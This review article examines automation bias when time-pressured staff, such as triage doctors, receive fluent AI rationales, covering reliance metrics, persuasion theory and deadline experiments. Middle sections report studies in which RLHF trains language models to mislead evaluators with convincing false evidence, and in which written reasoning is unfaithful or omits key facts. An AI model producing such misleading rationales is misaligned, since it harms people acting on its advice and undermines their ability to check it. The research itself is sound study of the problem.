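# Persuasive AI explanations and automation bias in staff who must decide quickly

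## The decision, the two kinds of error and how they are measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking other available information. It is a concern for people who work with a machine but make the final decision, such as doctors, emergency dispatchers, pilots and military staff. Many of them now receive written reasons with the machine's proposal, and some have a minute or less to respond. The reasons might help them catch the machine's mistakes, but might also make every proposal easier to accept, including the wrong ones.

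*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) describes emergency department triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, as a conversation under time pressure. A nurse asks what is wrong, measures the vital signs and takes a short history. The result is an urgency level, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 on the Emergency Severity Index. Suppose a 61-year-old man comes in with pain under the breastbone. The software proposes level 4, with the explanation that he has a history of reflux, the pain began after a heavy meal, and his pulse and blood pressure are normal. The doctor in charge has about a minute to accept or change the level. The nurse's notes also record that the man is sweating and that his left arm aches, but the explanation omits both facts.

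Software of this kind makes mistakes. Earlier triage tools matched the reference grade in 63% of cases, according to *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026). *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint* tested large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from text and write fluent prose, in 50 simulated turn-by-turn triage conversations. On a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, three clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929, and the best model scored 0.295.

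The doctor in this example is the operator, the member of staff who accepts or rejects the machine's recommendation. A recommendation is the diagnosis, action or classification that the machine proposes, here level 4. The paragraph beneath it is the rationale, which gives the machine's reasons in words. An explanation is anything a system shows to account for a recommendation, including a rationale. Time pressure means a deadline or workload that leaves the operator less time than they would otherwise take. A one-minute limit may therefore create time pressure when the doctor assesses the man with the aching arm, but not when the patient has a sprained ankle.

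### A term from the cockpit

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research of the 1990s. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) credits it to Kathleen Mosier and her co-workers, who were studying pilots in a simulated flight. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, uses the term for two kinds of error. Both arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning a rule of thumb that saves them from looking for information themselves.

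*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on four years of this work, defines the two errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The doctor who accepts level 4 for a man having a heart attack makes this error. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. An example is a doctor who overlooks a deteriorating patient in the waiting room because the monitoring software raised no alarm.

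Rationales mainly affect commission errors, because a system that flags nothing gives no rationale. But the triage example involves some of both kinds of error. The doctor may act on a wrong triage level partly because nothing in the paragraph drew attention to the sweating.

Later writers use the term more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even in the face of contradictory information. The older definition has an advantage for work against a deadline, because applying it means asking what other information the operator could have checked. The note about the left arm is on the screen, but it is less clear whether it counts as available to someone with 60 seconds and a paragraph to read.

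Alberdi and colleagues also object to the term "over-reliance" because it implies that the operator is to blame for trusting the machine too much. They had studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, and found that it increased some readers' errors on some cases, which could happen even if readers distrusted the tool. They propose that errors could rise without any deference to the software, because dismissing false marks leaves less time to search the rest of the image. It is therefore safest to treat overreliance as a count of what people did, without assuming why they did it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also separate overreliance from trust, since trust is a state of mind and people also follow a machine to save time or reduce their workload.

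### What a single score hides

Overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, and underreliance is the share of right recommendations that the operator rejects. The two have different denominators, and combining them into one figure causes much confusion.

The table below gives 100 invented cases, in 80 of which the machine is right. Each case has only two possible answers, so an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation always ends up with the correct one. (Real triage is less kind. A doctor can reject a wrong level 4 and choose an equally wrong level 3.)

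| | Operator A | Operator B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendations accepted, of 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Agreement with the machine | 100% | 80% |
| Correct final decisions | 80% | 80% |
| Overreliance | 100% | 50% |
| Underreliance | 0% | 12.5% |

Operator A accepts every recommendation, so the hospital would get the same decisions without an operator. Operator B catches half of the machine's mistakes but also overturns ten correct recommendations, which leaves the two operators equally accurate. Which of them a hospital should prefer depends on how much harm the mistakes do. If the machine's errors are heart attacks graded as indigestion, while B's own errors only move some patients up the queue, B is far better, but accuracy doesn't measure that difference.

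The arithmetic follows Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, who work through a similar example with ten decisions. Their definitions imply a simple identity:

final accuracy = machine accuracy + wrong recommendations overridden − right recommendations overridden

with every term as a percentage of all cases. For B that is 80 + 10 − 10. Write *p* for the share of cases in which the machine is right, *o* for overreliance and *u* for underreliance, and the operator improves on the machine only when (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*) is larger than *pu*. At *p* = 0.8, one percentage point of underreliance costs as much accuracy as four points of overreliance. At *p* = 0.95 it costs as much as nineteen. Give Operator B that better machine and the same two rates, and B drags accuracy down from 95% to about 86%, while Operator A scores 95% and still catches nothing. So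 the better the machine, the more a plain accuracy score rewards accepting everything.

How often an operator agrees with the machine is an even worse guide. An operator who accepts 80 of the 100 recommendations is right every time if the 20 rejected ones are all wrong, but is right in only 60 cases if the 20 rejected ones are all correct. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point with a machine that is right two-thirds of the time and an operator who follows it two-thirds of the time. The operator's final accuracy can then be anything from 33.3% to 100%.

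This matters most when somebody adds an explanation and measures the change. Suppose an explanation leads Operator B to accept 78 of the right recommendations and 15 of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, but overreliance rises from 50% to 75%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a result in the same direction. Written explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, so the explanations had not measurably helped them tell right advice from wrong.

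Skitka's report describes a much older case, a simulated flying task with 80 students and a scripted aid rather than an AI model. On average, students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events than students without it (88.67 against 83.68). But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for unaided students, and followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives.

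An evaluation therefore needs to measure two separate quantities. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the probability that people follow the machine from their ability to tell the situations apart. A rationale that changes only the probability makes people follow the machine more often, or less often, in every situation. To work as a check, a rationale has to improve their ability to tell the situations apart.

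### What the operator would have done alone

Even separate counts don't show whether the advice caused an error. If the doctor accepts a wrong level 4, the machine may have misled her, or she may have reached level 4 herself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that when a person's first judgement matches the advice, nobody can tell from the outcome whether the person relied on the advice.

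Many researchers therefore use a human-first design, which records the operator's judgement before showing the AI's advice. An AI-first design shows the advice before the operator has formed a view. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used the two-step, human-first procedure. This procedure allows narrower measures that count only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. For example, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams answering questions with AI help were misled in 1.7% of the cases where their own first answer was correct, and passed up 3.9% of their chances to take correct help. The second figure rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer. These percentages are not comparable with the overreliance rates in the table above because they have a different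 denominator.

Recording a first judgement has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many work settings include no such step, and that people may anchor on their own first guess. It also takes time, which the triage doctor lacks. And it is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes the operator think before accepting a recommendation, so it may reduce the error it is meant to measure. Using a comparison group that works without the machine, like Skitka's unaided students, avoids this step but shows only the aid's average effect.

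Studies also use different terms for the same outcome. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three sets of terms. When a person starts out wrong, receives correct advice and takes it, the outcome is called "appropriate reliance" in one set, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. A reader who compares studies by their headline terms can easily mistake a good result for a bad one, or the reverse.

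### How a rationale differs from other explanations

Most of these measures date from systems that produced a single label. An LLM has learned from a large body of text to continue a passage plausibly, so it can give a triage level and also write a paragraph supporting it, in the confident tone of a good referral letter.

Older kinds of explanation leave the operator to work out what the display means for the decision. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the machine's output. Related methods list how far each input, such as age or blood pressure, pushed the result up or down. A confidence score is a number such as 87%, and an explanation by similar cases shows the patient beside earlier ones. A rationale provides the interpretation as well, through an argument that includes some facts, leaves out others and reaches a conclusion.

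That makes a rationale easier to follow and possibly harder to check. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) hypothesizes that a doctor can check a mark on an image with little effort by looking at the spot, whereas checking a diagnosis in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. He considers the common worry that fluent language worsens automation bias plausible, but reports that none of the studies he identified had tested this directly.

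Another difficulty is faithfulness, which is how closely a rationale matches what produced the recommendation. Sánchez notes that explanations computed after a prediction are approximations, and that different methods can contradict each other about the same prediction. This applies to heat maps too, but a heat map that highlights an irrelevant corner of an image at least looks odd, while an unfaithful written explanation can read perfectly well.

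Rationales can also be partly right. Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to score a user who accepts an LLM's argument but rejects its recommendation, or the reverse. The triage doctor still chooses a single final level, so overreliance and underreliance remain usable measures. However, neither would include the error if the doctor corrected the level and then copied a false detail from the paragraph into the patient's record.

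### Three features to look for in a study

An experiment's results apply more to the triage desk if its operators read a fluent rationale, were professionals doing their own kind of work, and faced a real deadline, but few studies meet all three conditions.

For the reasons above, a result about heat maps or confidence scores may not apply to prose explanations. A short template sentence is a borderline case because it uses words but makes hardly any argument.

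Studies of appropriate reliance most often lack professional users. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias occurs in both naive and expert participants. But a doctor has knowledge that could expose a bad argument, which a lay participant often lacks. Many of the studies that do recruit professionals are vignette studies, in which participants judge written or pictured cases instead of real patients or events, usually with nothing at stake.

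For this purpose, a deadline is real if it gives people less time than they would otherwise take. A clock that only records how long they took does not count, nor does a limit so generous that nobody reaches it. Reading the rationale also takes time. At about 240 words a minute, a 120-word paragraph takes half of the doctor's minute, which leaves her 30 seconds to look at the nurse's notes and the patient.

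## Theory: why reasons persuade, and when accepting unchecked is sensible

A doctor who spends half of her minute reading the software's paragraph needs it to help her judge whether level 4 is right. Psychologists have described several ways the paragraph could persuade her without helping her judge. Most of their evidence comes from settings unlike an emergency department, so applying it to a doctor reading a fluent rationale under a deadline involves some conjecture.

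### How a reason can persuade without being a good one

The simplest worry is that easy-to-read prose seems true. Psychologists have found that people tend to rate short statements as truer when they are familiar or easy to process. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, came fairly close to testing this effect on AI rationales, using mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They had an LLM rewrite the justifications for three models' answers in simpler language, without changing the answers, and measured how well raters could tell right answers from wrong ones. On grade-school arithmetic, simpler wording lowered the raters' score for all three models, by 0.058 to 0.080 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On harder mathematics and factual questions, the changes were mostly smaller, with some scores rising and others falling. The raters were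 also LLMs, though, and the rewriting may have removed details that would have exposed a mistake.

Another possibility is that people respond to the mere presence of a reason. The classic evidence is an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard no reason, some an empty one ("because I have to make copies") and some a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

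| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Popular accounts usually leave out the second row and overlook how few people took part. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, pooled the two rows and found that the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the difference could easily be noise. The gap for small favours is larger, 33 points with a standard error of 14, but Gelman objects that it is one of many comparisons available in a small sample. Langer and colleagues, however, report that they had predicted that gap. A partial replication by Folkes (1984), *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, found that people did attend to the content of the reason.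 Fewer agreed when it was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

It is hard to say which row of the table the triage doctor belongs in. Her decision matters much more than a place at the copier, which should make her read closely. But accepting level 4 is more like granting the small favour, because it takes one click and rejecting it takes work, whereas the large favour took effort to grant.

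Anchoring could add to the effect. In many experiments, seeing a number first shifts people's own estimates towards it. On one account, they start from that number and adjust until the answer seems reasonable. A doctor who starts at level 4 and then reads about the sweating might move first to level 3 and reach level 2 only with more time, so a deadline could leave her at level 3. Anchoring is well established for numerical estimates, but it is a conjecture that a deadline cuts the adjustment short when the anchor comes with a written argument.

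People in a hurry may also want less evidence before they decide. In a standard model of quick decisions, people collect evidence until it reaches a threshold, which they lower when time is short. Suppose the doctor normally wants to be 95% sure but settles for 85% when the waiting room is full. If a rationale raises her confidence from 80% to 89%, she stops looking on a busy day but would continue on a quiet one. This model works well for simple perceptual tasks, but assessing a paragraph of medical argument is a very different task. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) summarises a related theory of persuasion from 1980, in which signs of expertise count for more when people cannot fully process a message. A rationale that reads like a good referral letter shows such signs whether or not its content is right.

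Finally, readers may take visible reasoning for understanding. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" encourage people to treat an LLM as something that thinks. They argue that this makes deference possible, and that people defer when they also believe the machine knows more than they do. They did not test this experimentally, but Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report consistent data in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Their participants judged answers from an LLM, half of which were wrong. Those who called the model's written reasoning helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. Those who called it unhelpful accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. However, participants rated the reasoning after deciding, so some may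 have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

### A test for whether a rationale helps

All these mechanisms would make a rationale persuasive, which is no fault if it persuades mainly when the machine is right. Bayes' rule shows how much a convincing rationale should raise the operator's confidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong)

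Odds are the chance that the recommendation is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. The fraction is how often rationales convince the operator when the recommendation is right, divided by how often they convince her when it is wrong. If it equals 1, the fact that a rationale convinces her is no evidence that the recommendation is right.

In an illustrative example, a machine is right 80% of the time, so the prior odds that its recommendation is right are 4 to 1. If its rationales convince the doctor in 90% of the cases where it is right and 45% of the cases where it is wrong, a convincing rationale doubles the odds to 8 to 1, and the chance that the recommendation is right rises to 89%. If they instead convince the doctor in 85% of the cases where it is wrong, the chance rises only to 81%. The doctor may feel equally sure in both situations.

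An unconvincing rationale is informative too. It lowers the chance that the recommendation is right from 80% to 42% with the first machine, but only to 73% with the second. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the operator accepts the recommendation when the rationale convinces her and rejects it otherwise. She gets 83 of 100 cases right with the first machine but 75 with the second, fewer than the 80 she would get right by accepting everything.

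Palod and colleagues measured the quantities that the formula needs. They gave high-school graduates problems from India's hardest engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow the problems but not solve them. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, supplied the answers, and each group of 25 people saw them in a different format. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, with a small bonus for accuracy and no deadline. The last two columns below apply Bayes' rule to the results, counting an answer as convincing if the participant accepted it and assuming that the machine is right 80% of the time.

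| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 82% |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 84% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 84% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 85% |

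Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", which is a stronger claim than their data support. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by 3.8. With about 100 wrong answers per group, 3.8 points is about four answers, too few to show that the argument made people accept more mistakes. The results do suggest that one-sided rationales have a ratio much closer to 1 than to 2, at least for readers who cannot solve the problem themselves.

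Readers who can solve the problem themselves may gain even less from a justification. Zhu and colleagues gave competition-style mathematics to 19 undergraduates who had passed a skills test. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. The LLM raters improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they had to respond without working through the problem. A justification seems to help most when it supplies something the reader could not have worked out, and an experienced doctor presumably needs less of that. This is a guess from a small study, but it matters for professional operators, who hold their jobs because they can judge for themselves.

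### Whether the rationale reports the real reasons

Participants in Palod and colleagues' study found the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI, R1, had reached its answer. They rated it helpful for this purpose 83.0% of the time, against 56.5% for R1's own written reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the argument after R1 had answered, so the argument could not show how R1 had reached its answer.

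Faithfulness is difficult to measure because nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from a large neural network. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a separate explanation of an opaque model can never be perfectly faithful and complete, because it would then amount to the model itself.

Researchers therefore look for inconsistent behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes warning signs such as a model giving arguments for the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, or changing its answer because of a hint in the question and generating an argument to fit. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which researchers cut the written reasoning short, reword it or insert a mistake. If inserting a mistake doesn't change the answer, the written steps probably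 weren't producing it.

Newer models do somewhat better. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* found that models which write out long reasoning before they answer are generally more faithful, though not entirely so. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three such models (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. But that comparison used only one multiple-choice test and only hints that prompt a model to agree with the user. *Lie to Me* also describes work on models that appear faithful but leave key factors out of their reasoning, as the triage paragraph leaves out the sweating.

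The doctor needs a rationale that looks worse when the recommendation is wrong, and faithfulness helps with that only when the software's real reason is visibly bad. Suppose the software wrongly chose level 4 because the patient's record mentions reflux. A paragraph that reported this accurately would be faithful, but it would also be a convincing argument for the wrong level. A paragraph that a second model wrote afterwards might save the patient if it mentioned his left arm, even if it didn't report the software's real reason. If the software had instead chosen level 4 because the man walked in without help, a faithful paragraph would let the doctor see the mistake that an unfaithful one would hide.

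### Whether training for approval makes mistakes more convincing

The ratio in Bayes' rule depends partly on how developers train an LLM. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This rewards correctness if the raters can recognise a correct answer, and otherwise rewards whatever looks correct to them.

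Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on people and set a time limit, which is unusual for this subject. For the reading task they used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and recruited 35 people through a freelancing site, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Participants saw a story along with the model's answer and argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers about the story was correct. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word), which take roughly 15 minutes to read. In a second task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge a program.

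RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, but it made evaluators much more likely to accept wrong output. In the reading task, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after training, so the rise wasn't due to slacking. Before RLHF, the model's mistakes were often easy to spot because its arguments started in favor of one answer and ended in favor of the other. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable.

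These would be the strongest results on the question if the training had been sound. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward model never received the story. This left the model little to learn except how to sound right. When they gave both models the full story in one setting and switched to the newer Llama 3.1, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with people, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes were more convincing. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was deliberate, because real evaluators also work with limited information.

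Even on the critics' reading, the experiment shows what training for approval can do when the judge cannot check the answer. Raters of medical advice may be in that position. A rater who sees only a short case summary and a proposed triage level doesn't know whether the patient turned out to be having a heart attack. *RLHS* (2025) reports the same problem in simulated shopping advice, where customers' satisfaction and the real value of the advice diverged during RLHF. The model learned, for instance, to claim falsely that a product had 8K resolution. When the ratings came after a simulation of the advice's consequences, the advice became more truthful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which tested two small Llama models, also links RLHF to greater indifference to truth.

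Zhu and colleagues tested Tulu 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at several stages of its training. They looked at wrong arithmetic answers that had fooled a rater who saw only the answer. After reading the model's justification, raters caught 71.7% of these errors when the model had learned only from example answers, and 60.2% after it had also been trained on preferences. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing removed cues to the errors, but they didn't isolate fluency as the cause. A better model also makes fewer mistakes, and the ones that remain may be harder to catch for other reasons. The preferences were probably not human, since *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that the preference data for Tulu 3 came from AI judges of about GPT-4's ability.

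An AI judge's preferences may differ from a person's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models trained to predict human preferences chose the more structured of two responses 89.5% of the time. Across several such features of style, the models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons. Some of the polish in an LLM's rationale may therefore reflect the scoring model's preferences more than what persuades people.

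Research on political persuasion is mixed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that where extra training made models more persuasive, it tended to make them less accurate. But Dalmiere and colleagues found that preference training added almost no persuasiveness to a Llama 3.1 model already trained on examples of persuasive argument (835 participants; a standardised difference of 0.03, where 0.2 counts as small). They measured changes in political opinion, which is different from failing to notice a mistake.

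So the incentive exists wherever raters cannot verify answers, but its effect on operators who use 2026 models is unknown. The before-and-after comparisons of approval training all used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The closest evidence on larger models comes from Zhu and colleagues, who compared seven models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. The most accurate models tended to give the justifications that helped least in telling right answers from wrong ones, and they fell short mainly when the model's answer was wrong.

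### When accepting without a check makes sense

So far, accepting a wrong recommendation has looked like a failure. But checking takes time and can go wrong, and an operator who knows this may reasonably decide to skip it. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *d* the share of wrong recommendations that a check would catch, and *f* the share of right ones that it would lead the operator to reject. Let *H* be the harm from accepting a wrong recommendation, *H′* the harm from rejecting a right one, and *c* the cost of the delay. Checking pays if

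(1 − *a*)*dH* > *afH′* + *c*

The left side is the harm the check prevents, averaged over all cases, and the right side is the harm it causes plus the loss from the delay.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time, and that accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one each cause 100 units of harm. A careful check that catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of right recommendations prevents an average of 6 units of harm per recommendation and causes 4.5, so it is worthwhile if the delay causes less than 1.5. A rushed check that catches 30% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of right recommendations prevents 3 units and causes 9, so it does net harm even if it takes no time. An operator who can manage only the rushed check does better to accept every recommendation, although her measured overreliance will then be 100%.

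If the harms are equal and checking causes no delay, this is the same as the earlier condition for an operator to improve on the machine's accuracy. When the machine is right 90% of the time, a check has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. The careful check meets this threshold because it is twelve times as likely, but the rushed one is only three times as likely. The condition also explains why people could learn from experience with a good machine to stop checking, without any failure of vigilance. It is consistent with maze experiments in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made checking easier.

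Lack and colleagues discuss a philosophical version of this argument. On one theory of authority, if someone is more likely than you to reach the right answer, their judgement should replace your own weighing of the evidence, as when a patient relies on a doctor. Lack and colleagues accept that a machine can have this authority for a particular task when its users understand what it does and doesn't do. Afroogh and colleagues similarly base reliance on consistent performance and outputs that people can verify, and distinguish it from understanding how the machine works. Both views justify deference by the machine's record, so neither gives the operator a reason to defer more when an explanation is well written.

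The case for deference is weaker when the harms are unequal, as they are in triage. If *H* is 1,000 and *H′* stays at 100, even the rushed check prevents 30 units of harm and causes 9. Whether to defer also depends on how accurate the software is on cases like the one at hand. Software that is right 90% of the time overall might be right only 60% of the time about chest pain in patients with a history of reflux. At 60%, even with equal harms, the rushed check prevents 12 units of harm and causes 6, before counting the harm from delay. A doctor who deferred because of the overall figure would be making a mistake and couldn't detect it from that figure.

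A good rationale could help by showing her which cases to check. In the earlier example of two machines that are right 80% of the time, suppose that a careful check is possible, both harms are 100 and the delay adds a harm of 5. With the machine whose rationales convince in 45% of wrong cases, checking is worthwhile only when the paragraph fails to convince, which is in 19 cases out of 100. With the machine whose rationales convince in 85% of wrong cases, checking is worthwhile in all 100. (This assumes that a check works equally well whether or not the paragraph convinces, which is optimistic, since a mistake backed by a convincing argument is probably harder to catch.) The second machine's paragraphs therefore save her no checking, and she still has to find the time to read them.

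## Laboratory experiments that impose a deadline

To study how time pressure affects people like the triage doctor, researchers give some participants less time than others and keep everything else the same. Most of these experiments used students or crowd workers, and machines that gave no reasons or very short ones. In some experiments, people under time pressure followed the machine more, while in others the pressure made no difference or had the opposite effect. Much of this disagreement seems to come from differences in how reliable the machine was and which part of the decision the time limit shortened.

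### Aids that give no reasons

The simplest aids only mark a case as dangerous or safe. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with 5 or 10 seconds per bag. For half the bags, a red or green signal came first and was right 85% of the time. A grey mask covered each image, and participants used the mouse to move a small window that revealed the part beneath it, so the researchers could measure how much of each bag participants had inspected.

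Accuracy, averaged over bags with and without the signal, was 90.4% with a 10-second limit and 83.7% with a 5-second limit. Most of the loss came from missed weapons. People stopped searching weapon-free bags sooner when they had less time or had the signal. But the shorter limit did not make them rely on the signal more. Participants got 88.3% of bags right without the signal and 86.3% with it, so relying on it more would have been a poor strategy.

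People have more reason to defer to an aid when it is more reliable. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two luggage-screening experiments with aids of high and low reliability and a time limit as short as 4.5 seconds. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, also by Rieger and Manzey, reports a later pair of experiments in which people searched for target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made unaided people worse at telling images with a target from images without one, but it did not have this effect on people with a highly reliable aid. People searched less under time pressure and less when they had the aid, so they were probably following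 it without checking thoroughly. People with the aid still did worse than the aid alone at both levels of time pressure, presumably because they sometimes overruled it, and someone who overrules a very reliable aid after a brief look is usually wrong.

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found that participants looking for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on the aid under time pressure. This improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Rice and colleagues saw pressure as a possible remedy for people's reluctance to follow a good aid. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, a follow-up with 72 students and a 95% reliable aid, calls this greater dependence under pressure a "time pressure heuristic". The benefit seems larger for targets that are hard to find, where a person's own search adds least.

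Rieger and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiments used much tighter limits, which may have left people no choice but to follow the aid. If so, a moderate deadline can be worse than an extreme one when the aid is very good. People with almost no time would accept its recommendations, while those with slightly more time would check them in a rush and lose more by rejecting correct ones than they gain by catching errors.

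None of this work involved professional screeners. The aid gave a coloured signal with no written explanation, so participants could only inspect the bag themselves or rely on the signal.

### Sick aliens and a 60-second timer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used a task that takes more thought. Participants recruited online played doctors prescribing medicines to fictional aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. One alien had thirst, bloating, vomiting, migraine and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog implied low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquillisers. The AI recommended tranquillisers and gave low blood pressure as the reason. This written explanation was only a few words long, and participants could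 verify it by finding one rule.

Some aliens had a second-best medicine that treated fewer of the symptoms and earned half a point. The researchers set the AI to recommend the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, which gives it an accuracy score of 70%. They counted accepting any recommendation other than the best as overreliance, so their count includes cases where people accepted a medicine that worked.

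The deadline was soft: participants could still answer after time ran out. A timer counted down from 60 seconds for each alien, turned orange at 10 and red at 0, and then ran into negative numbers. A second timer showed how much of the shift remained. The AI-first groups saw the recommendation and its reason with the puzzle. The human-first groups saw them after giving a first answer, which they then had 20 seconds on the timer to revise.

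In the larger experiment, with 316 people, each participant worked for 20 minutes either with timers or without them.

| Advice | Timers | Accuracy score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| AI-first | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| AI-first | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Human-first | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Human-first | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

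Timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008) among people who saw the AI's advice before answering. Among people who answered first, the rise was 8 points, which is weak evidence of any change. With timers, people who saw the advice first were faster than those who answered first but overrelied more. Without timers, the two groups did not clearly differ.

The accuracy column is less alarming than the overreliance column. About 40 in every 100 recommendations were not the best available, so 18 points of extra overreliance means about seven more bad acceptances per 100 aliens, and some of those still earned half a point. People without advice lost 15 points of accuracy when the timers appeared, so AI-first advice added more accuracy under time pressure (23 points) than when people had plenty of time (11 points). Swaroop and colleagues did not report underreliance, but the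 hurried participants may well have accepted more of the right recommendations too.

### Why the smaller experiment found no clear rise

Swaroop and colleagues had first run a version with 159 people, in which overreliance on AI-first advice was 51% without timers and 56% with them (p = 0.13). Each participant worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers, and so served as their own comparison. This design is normally the more sensitive one, but it assumes that people return to their old habits when the timers disappear. These participants kept working at the faster pace after the timers were removed.

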